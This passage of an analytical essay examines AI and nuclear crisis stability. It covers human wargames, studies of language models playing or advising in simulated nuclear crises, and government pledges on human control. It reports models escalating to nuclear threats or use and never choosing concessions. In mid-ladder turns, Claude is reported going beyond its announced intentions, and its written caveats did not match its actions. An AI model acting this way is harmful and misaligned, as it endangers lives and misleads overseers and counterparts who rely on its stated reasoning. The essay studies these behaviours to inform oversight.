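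The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of pressure they chose in the first round or in how forceful it was. CSIS's conclusion that levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy goes further than the experiment allows, because the organisers varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and neither group faced a rival without any. With only 29 people, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. There may have been an effect, since players who knew about Purple's AI picked the mildest signals ten times and the others only four times. Those who knew expected Purple's AI-assisted networks to detect weak signals. RAND's doubts about machines may still hold, because software can detect a small withdrawal but misjudge what it means.

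Only one of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it came in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and discussed leaving a way out for Purple's leaders and their algorithms. Those who did not know chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that escalation might end the fighting. Neither group used nuclear weapons. The result suggests that uncertainty about a rival's machines becomes more dangerous once fighting has started, but it may be a fluke and needs to be tested again with more players.

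In the discussions, some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated data and giving even worse advice. Cutting a rival's communications might also trigger an automatic system that treats silence as a sign of attack. Other players wanted to hit the part of the network that supports decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down. No AI system made a decision in these exercises, so they tested how people think about a rival's machines but could not test a flash war.

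### Attacking the other side's nuclear controls

A larger series of games came closer to testing the first-strike condition. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players form 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equal neighbour. Each team was randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first group had a cyber exploit, a way into the neighbour's nuclear command system (NC3) that would probably stop the neighbour from launching for a time. The second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

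In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the territory. No team used nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

| What the team had | Teams that launched a nuclear attack in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| An exploit, and no weakness of its own | 21% |
| An exploit and a weakness | 11% |
| A weakness only | 0% |
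| Neither | 0% |

These percentages represent few teams: about six with only an exploit and about three with both launched an attack, if the groups were of equal size. The pattern still fits the condition. A team that believes it can switch off the enemy's missiles expects to lose less if it strikes first, so *L*₁ falls and a smaller *P* is enough. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both. Many paired it with conventional attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

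The condition is harder to apply to the teams with only a weakness. Many players on these teams said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear use, whereas many strategists had predicted that a state afraid of losing control of its missiles would use them early. One player explained that the team did not think it could launch at all. A weakness that makes waiting dangerous can also make a strike look useless, so it raises both *L*₁ and *L*₂.

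Players were much more confident about their own exploits than about the enemy's, although the briefings described both in nearly identical and equally uncertain terms. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. A leader who overrates a cyberattack would also underestimate *L*₁, and might discover the mistake only after the enemy had launched its surviving missiles.

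Many vulnerable teams in these games planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate launch, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. One team planned to order retaliation even for a successful attack on its NC3, and to tell the neighbour so. This would raise the neighbour's *L*₁, but a software failure that looked like a cyberattack could then start a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams chose automation. The teams only proposed these measures in written plans and never had to operate under them.

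The games also had no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The games are therefore better evidence of what tempts people than of how likely a nuclear war is. They also show how a group can restrain a leader. One player who had taken the role of head of state reported that the rest of the team had impeached the head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

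### What makes delegation steadying or dangerous

Automation is most likely to stabilize a crisis when it is used for warning and communication, where machines don't have to decide whether to launch. The roundtable introduction says that satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis. Better warning lowers a mistaken *P*, and secure communications help keep a rival's *L*₁ high.

But sensors that show a rival's mobile missiles have not moved can also help target them, which is the danger Shanahan describes. Suppose new sensors halve B's estimate of an attack from 30 to 15 per cent, but also let B destroy so many of A's missiles that *L*₁ falls from 600 to 120. The expected loss from waiting is now 150, which is more than *L*₁, so B strikes first even though it thinks an attack is less likely than before. A could prevent this by keeping weapons that the sensors cannot find.

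| | Delegation helps to steady a crisis if | It makes a crisis more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Software removes false alarms, and both sides can check its warnings | A machine can launch on a warning, or the rival has to guess what it may do |
| *L*₁ | The other side's retaliation would survive a first strike | Sensors or cyberattacks seem able to disarm the other side |
| *L*₂ | A state could absorb the first attack and still respond | A first attack on a few command centres would leave it helpless |
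| Time | Leaders use the minutes saved to check the evidence | Each side uses them to act sooner |

During a war, an attack meant to disrupt conventional operations may also damage nuclear warning systems, because some satellites and networks serve both. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* notes that even delaying a country's warning or communications can be the first step of a strike meant to destroy its missiles, so the victim may assume such a strike has begun. Software that filters out sensor errors will not remove this fear, because the damage is real and the victim is unsure what the attacker intends.

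Evidence from actual wars is more reassuring, though limited. According to the roundtable introduction, advanced missiles, cyberattacks and satellite intelligence have not yet contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. The Pentagon is also adopting AI faster outside nuclear command than within it. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses have lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that the American military has already used AI to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran. The first dangerous interactions are therefore more likely to occur between conventional forces, and nuclear decision-makers are more likely to learn of them through confusing reports of a fight already under way.

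### When only one side keeps humans in control

If A keeps people in charge and B does not, A can still slow an escalating exchange alone, because escalation takes two sides. Suppose B's program replies at 1.2 times the strength of each action and A's commanders reply at half strength. The actions then shrink by 40 per cent each round, and after five rounds they are less than a tenth of their original size. A's commanders also take longer to answer, which gives B's leaders time to notice what their program is doing. A's leaders might still think they are at a disadvantage because B's machines will act before A has finished deciding, and in a fight over a few ships they may be right.

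Half-strength replies would still let the fighting grow if B's program answered each action with three times the force. A might also lose ships while its commanders deliberated, and B might exploit A's reputation for restraint by pushing further each time. A can reduce its losses by automating defences that only shoot down incoming missiles, since destroying a missile gives B's program much less to retaliate against than bombing the base that fired it.

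Restraint also does not protect against a machine that launches because of its own error. An article about the RAND game, published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, argues that deterrence will now include humans deterring machines and machines deterring humans. Deterring a machine is an odd idea, because a program feels no fear. A threat made during the crisis can affect B's machine only if its designers anticipated that kind of threat, or if someone in B's government can still override the machine. A therefore needs a working line of communication to the people who can switch the machine off more than it needs a stronger threat.

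A can usually rely on human control of nuclear retaliation if its weapons and a lawful successor would survive the first strike. B's *L*₁ then stays high however slowly A decides. If A's forces are vulnerable, B may hope to finish the attack before A's leaders can agree on a response, and A will be tempted to automate. Automation would make a first strike more damaging to B. It would also leave two automated systems that could each respond to the other's error as if it were an attack, with no people on either side to interrupt them.

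This assumes that B knows people are in charge in A. If B's leaders suspect that A has secretly automated, they will raise their own *P* and may treat A's slow reply as a malfunction or a trick. In the CSIS games, players who could not tell how far their rival relied on AI hit harder than other players once the war had widened. A government that keeps people in control but cannot show it could face the same response.

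## How AI models behave in simulated crises

People made all the decisions in the RAND and CSIS games, so they could not test what an AI would recommend. Other researchers have tested this by giving the role of leader or adviser to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn patterns from huge collections of text and can pick a move in a game and write reasons for it.

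These experiments give some idea of the advice a model would give a person reviewing its output, and of what it might do if nobody reviewed it. Advice is much closer to current practice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he adds that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

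### Nuclear crises between models

In the best-known of these experiments, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

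On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values, which included −95 for complete surrender, 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

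| Share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or higher (limited nuclear strike) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher (threat against major cities) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The true figure may be lower, because he counts every action valued at 450 or more, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. A model that went straight to one of these threats would be counted as having used nuclear weapons even though it had fired none. Claude once explained that it had chosen such a threat to stay below actual nuclear use.

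No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and accidents caused it in the other two. Under the game's accident rule, any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in another, and accidents turned both into strategic nuclear war (1,000). In some footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but his main text contradicts this. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points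 out that both games ended at once, so they could not show how GPT-5.2 would have responded to the accident. Still, GPT-5.2 had escalated far enough for one accident to cause strategic nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and won six, whereas without one it reached 450 in only one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test can be dangerous in another. He accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because the deadline games used different scenarios. In one of them, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

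The rules also penalized concessions. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won the game. One scenario included a warning that the leader would lose allies by backing down. The game's design therefore partly explains the lack of concessions, but not entirely, since GPT-5.2 limited its escalation in the open-ended games under the same scoring.

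The games point to another risk of leaving models unsupervised. When Claude acted at the low end of the escalation ladder, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. When it acted between 200 and 500 on the ladder, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A rival negotiating with such a system would have had little reason to believe its assurances once the crisis became serious.

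### One recommendation at a time

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this simpler task. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

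In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

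The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues kept it at 1. A lower setting would probably have made the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

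The rate of nuclear options varied widely with the country the models advised. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and good advice might reflect that. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

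Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer options may have distorted that result. When the researchers reran a small sample with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. In the escalation sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

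The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can show that GLM recommends nuclear options more often than ERNIE, but not whether either model is more hawkish than the officials it might advise.

### Changing only the language

The wording of a question can matter even when its content stays the same. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Its opponent had no nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. These are the launch rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

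| Situation of the advised country | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, and can win only by launching | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with its opponent | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Certain to win without launching | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was already winning (13 per cent compared with 53 per cent), but in French and Portuguese it launched every time. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Changing the language is therefore not a dependable safeguard, and it can make a launch more likely.

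To check whether the translations caused the effect, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When it was certain to win, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, so the translations cannot explain the whole difference. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. This seems plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check what text the models were trained on.

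Without any instruction about its reasoning, the same model launched in 40 per cent of runs on the same English prompt. Adding one sentence that told it to write its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. A user who added that sentence would have no reason to expect it to affect a decision about nuclear war.

These launch rates are a poor guide to the advice a government would get. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, did not mention casualties and presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Touchent chose that framing because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The framing made it possible to compare languages, but it also removed the refusals that an official asking directly might well have received.

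### What has held up since 2024

The 2026 experiments follow two earlier studies of models that developers have since replaced. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 possible actions. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

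*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how AI models and national security experts handled a simulated crisis. An early version had 107 experts, and a later one had 214, in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president as Chinese militia boats gathered around an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the second round, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately.

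GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting. The models were bad at imitating a varied group of advisers. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the players' discussions showed what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony".

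The findings that have held up best are that models differ from one another, that their choices change with the scenario, and that one run does not reliably predict the next. It is less certain that models generally tend to escalate. Rivera and colleagues found that models rarely used nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues found the same two years later with newer models, but Payne found nuclear use in nearly every game.

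### Games in which the models found a way out

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players the leadership of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation. In the first test, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

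They suggest that escalation may come from the objective the game sets rather than from a disposition in the model. They ran each version only a few times, so this hypothesis needs testing, though it fits the other experiments fairly well.

| Experiment | How the models answered | Did they have something to win? | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | From a menu | Yes | Up to 95% of games |
| Touchent | From a scale | Yes | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, language and situation |
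| Jensen and colleagues | From a menu | No contest to win | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| League and Dawson, first two tests | In free text | Only aims they set themselves | Demonstrations in the first test only |
| League and Dawson, third test | In free text | Yes, for Red | Yes |

The benchmark's models also chose from a menu that included nuclear strikes, but they almost never picked them. A menu alone therefore doesn't seem to lead to nuclear use. But the experiments also used different models, stories and lengths of play, so the cause can't be identified from the table.

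Other explanations concern how models are trained. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 learned restraint in a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, but that a deadline could overcome it.

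League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap way to start separating these explanations: run one version of one model through the same crisis a few hundred times, varying whether it has a set goal and whether it has a menu. If the goal turns out to be the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because military staffs normally work towards a commander's objective and would probably put it in the prompt.

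### Attempts to reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can raise escalation, others might lower it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this idea in a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to make it less harmful. Each action had a score, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran the game ten times for each change.

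| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model writes about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change also cut nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per nation per game to zero. By contrast, a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to produce its own analysis of de-escalation seems to have worked better than giving it general advice.

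Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one scenario that began without a conflict, and escalation still occurred under every setting. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a lower score could mean either better judgment or passivity. Passivity can lead to defeat. GPT-5.2 lost all those open-ended games to opponents that had learned it would not respond.

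Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to their models' briefing: protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 then became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 less likely to hold fire. The models may have given more weight to the first two priorities, which the president had ranked above avoiding escalation.

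### How far the results carry over

Panda and Reddie object that games between models are not really wargames. People play wargames so that others can study human judgment under pressure, and a game without people produces data only about the models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how two presidents would behave. The objection matters less for human control, because anyone who oversees a model's advice needs data about the model.

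None of these experiments measured how leaders respond to the advice. An official might ignore a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike or accept it because of automation bias, and the experiments cannot show which is more likely. Jensen and colleagues list this question as future work.

The objection that prompts drive the results is largely right. GPT-5.2 appears in all three main 2026 studies. In Touchent's game it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. In Payne's it reached the level of nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of its appearances, and in the benchmark it chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers. None of these figures is the model's "real" rate of nuclear use. But models given identical prompts still behaved differently. In Touchent's English version, when launching was the only way to win, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs and Claude Haiku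 4.5 in 10 per cent.

The tested models also differ from the systems a military would use. A fielded system may have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say each configuration needs independent testing. Models change quickly too, and the three 2026 studies used three different versions of Claude Sonnet. These differences could make a fielded system safer or more dangerous than the models in the experiments, so public results cannot establish whether it is safe.

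### What an overseer would need to know

An officer who reads a model's recommendation in a crisis sees one answer, but would first need to know how often the model gives a different one. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on the same question, an officer who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that recommendation, and one who asks five times still has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). The system could run the question many times and report the spread of answers, but League and Dawson warn that repetition cannot reveal a bias that every run shares. They compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale.

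The officer would also need the full prompt, including the objective, the list of options and any instruction about how to reason. If the staff told the model to win a dispute, its recommendation partly reflects that instruction. If they gave it a fixed list of options, the list may omit the answer it would otherwise have given. Rerunning the question in another language, with a different objective or with the two countries swapped would show how much the recommendation depends on such choices. As with warning software, much of this checking would have to happen in peacetime, on the exact version of the model in use.

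A model's written reasons are an uncertain guide to its behavior. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of further escalation, and in the same turn it threatened the other side's cities. A reader could conclude from such a caveat that the model had taken the danger into account.

Forecasts of a rival's moves need just as much care. In two games with deadlines, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 had a record of not following through on its threats, and once added that this record might be hiding a real strike. Both times, Gemini predicted a milder move than the one GPT-5.2 then chose. An officer who receives a similar forecast should ask whether the rival's past restraint dates from when it still thought it could wait.

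## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but their statements differ in scope. Some cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader, while others cover only the leader's final decision.

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Later statements vary in wording, as shown in a list that the Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026. Several come from papers for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

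| State | Wording | Where and when | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | The weapons, with no steps named |
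| France, with Britain and the United States | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint paper for the NPT conference, August 2022; France cited it again in its 2026 report | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
| China, with the United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision only |
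| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Weapons in general |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National report to the 2026 NPT conference | The whole nuclear field, with no steps named |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | All decisions about nuclear weapons |
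| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | The decision only |

Israel and North Korea do not appear in the Association's list. Pakistan's statement is barely a pledge, because it supports a principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, a term that excludes Pakistan as the NPT uses it. But in 2024 Pakistan joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the wording about informing and executing.

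### What turns on the words

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is the narrowest of these promises. A state could keep it while automating the systems that detect missiles, assess the warning and draft strike options, as long as a leader made the final choice. The 2022 joint paper's pledge also covers those earlier steps, because it includes the word "informing". The false alarm of 1983 showed that a person has the best chance of catching an error during those steps.

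In Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the rule that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This policy leaves out warning and advice, so it is narrower than what the US government has told other states. For the steps it does cover, it is stricter than a promise of human control, because "positive" means that somebody has to do something. An officer who only watches a machine and could stop it does not meet that requirement.

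Three invented arrangements bring out the differences.

| Arrangement | 2022 joint paper | Section 1638 | 2024 US–China statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software discards radar tracks and nobody reviews them | Conflicts, if discarding tracks is "critical" | Compatible | Compatible |
| The president orders a strike and software fires the missiles without crews | Conflicts | Conflicts | Compatible |
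| Software launches unless the president objects within five minutes | Unclear, since a veto may count as control | Conflicts | Unclear, for the same reason |

The scope of the pledge in the first row depends on who decides which actions are critical. A government could classify the sorting of radar tracks as routine data processing and put it outside the pledge. The American report of May 2026 drops the phrase "all actions critical to", which appeared in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, and adds "in all cases". The quoted sentence leaves open whether the new promise is broader, because it no longer exempts actions that are not critical, or weaker, because a single person somewhere in the warning chain might now be enough to satisfy it.

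Both American versions also cover decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, so software that halted a strike without a person's approval would break the pledge, just as software that started one would. The pledge therefore protects the president's ability to have an order carried out, as well as guarding against unauthorised launch.

Of these statements, only Britain's specifies political control. It applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it openly leaves room for such use. China's white paper says that people must take "ultimate responsibility". A government could satisfy that by naming someone to answer for a launch afterwards, even if that person had no way to prevent it. The paper's stated purpose for human control is to prevent unauthorised actions, which does not cover an authorised launch based on a false alarm.

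In its report, Russia claims that people have a decisive role and that the country's highest leaders exercise strict oversight. This is hard to apply to Perimeter, which the Soviet Union designed for use if its leaders were dead. If a junior officer in a bunker made the final choice, as Thompson describes, Russia could say that human judgment was decisive, but the leaders' oversight would have been limited to switching the system on beforehand.

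Russia also opposes terms that would make such claims more specific. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it called human control of AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define the term. It raised the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and words such as "traceability" and "explainability".

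The objection has some merit, since even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. But states usually settle a treaty's definitions through negotiation, and Russia's position would keep the terms that need defining out of the treaty. Russia's own 2026 report relies on "human involvement and judgment", which is no clearer. Russia alone interprets that report, whereas other parties could dispute its reading of a treaty.

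All these statements concern whether people are present or in charge. None of the quoted passages promises a minimum time for deliberation, evidence from outside the software, or protection for an officer who refuses. A government could keep even the broadest of these promises and still give its president only one machine's report and three minutes to read it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

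In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the 2024 Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between Washington and Beijing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

The September texts set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes nearly identical sentences from the two governments. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version used "AI". The White House also said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese version said in November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's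 text did not use it. Neither quoted passage mentions human control of weapons.

At the White House, Xi himself said that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was talking about how AI is developed, and a country could keep its AI laboratories under firm control and still give a machine part of a launch decision, or do the reverse.

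The stronger claim came only from the US side, after the November meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been in Shenzhen, told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

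China's public account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not report a promise by either leader about military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

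| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel on "super intelligence" | The same two measures on "AI"; Xi calls for human control of AI's development |
| November, Shenzhen | Bessent says both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved | Xi says both countries should ensure that AI stays under human control |
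| Written promise on military decisions | None | None |

The accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, since a general call for human control could easily include military decisions. But nothing in Beijing's published words would prevent a Chinese official from denying the narrower promise. Trump did not clear this up. He told reporters that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story published by KJZZ.

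Bessent's wording also shifts. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would cover the choice of a single target, but the second might cover only the start of a campaign. In that case, drones could pick their own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control". The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg described it, has AI initiating actions while people monitor them, and those people would count as involved. The reported agreement therefore covers more kinds of force than the 2024 statement but requires less human control. In the accounts of the November meeting by VOA, NPR and Global Times, neither president repeated the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons.

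Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must be left to humans. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need those scenarios to draft a definition.

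Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, by Kang, reports that the White House said afterwards that the three governments would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, and that the leaders had reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The reported parts of the statement do not mention AI. The talks could still matter, because in July the Arms Control Association had found no active discussion among the major nuclear powers of how to implement or enforce human control.

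### The UN vote of December 2025

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demanded that "human control and oversight" of these systems continue until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution, but the UN's summary does not list which states abstained, so it does not show whether these three supported it.

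The American, British and French votes look odd given their 2022 promise. The summary does not include the three countries' reasons, but other votes that day help narrow them down.

The reference to eliminating nuclear weapons probably does not explain the votes on its own, although these three governments often resist pressure to disarm. None of them voted against another resolution, on a "common roadmap" to a world without nuclear weapons, that contained nearly the same phrase. Only China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Nicaragua opposed that one. Still, a government may tolerate the phrase in a general text and dislike it in one about its command systems.

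The difference in scope is a more likely reason. The 2022 promise covers actions critical to informing and executing a decision, while the resolution covers command systems, including those without AI. Read literally, the resolution would require human control of software that reroutes a message around a jammed satellite or tests a radio link. A government could automate such tasks and keep its own pledge without meeting the Assembly's demand.

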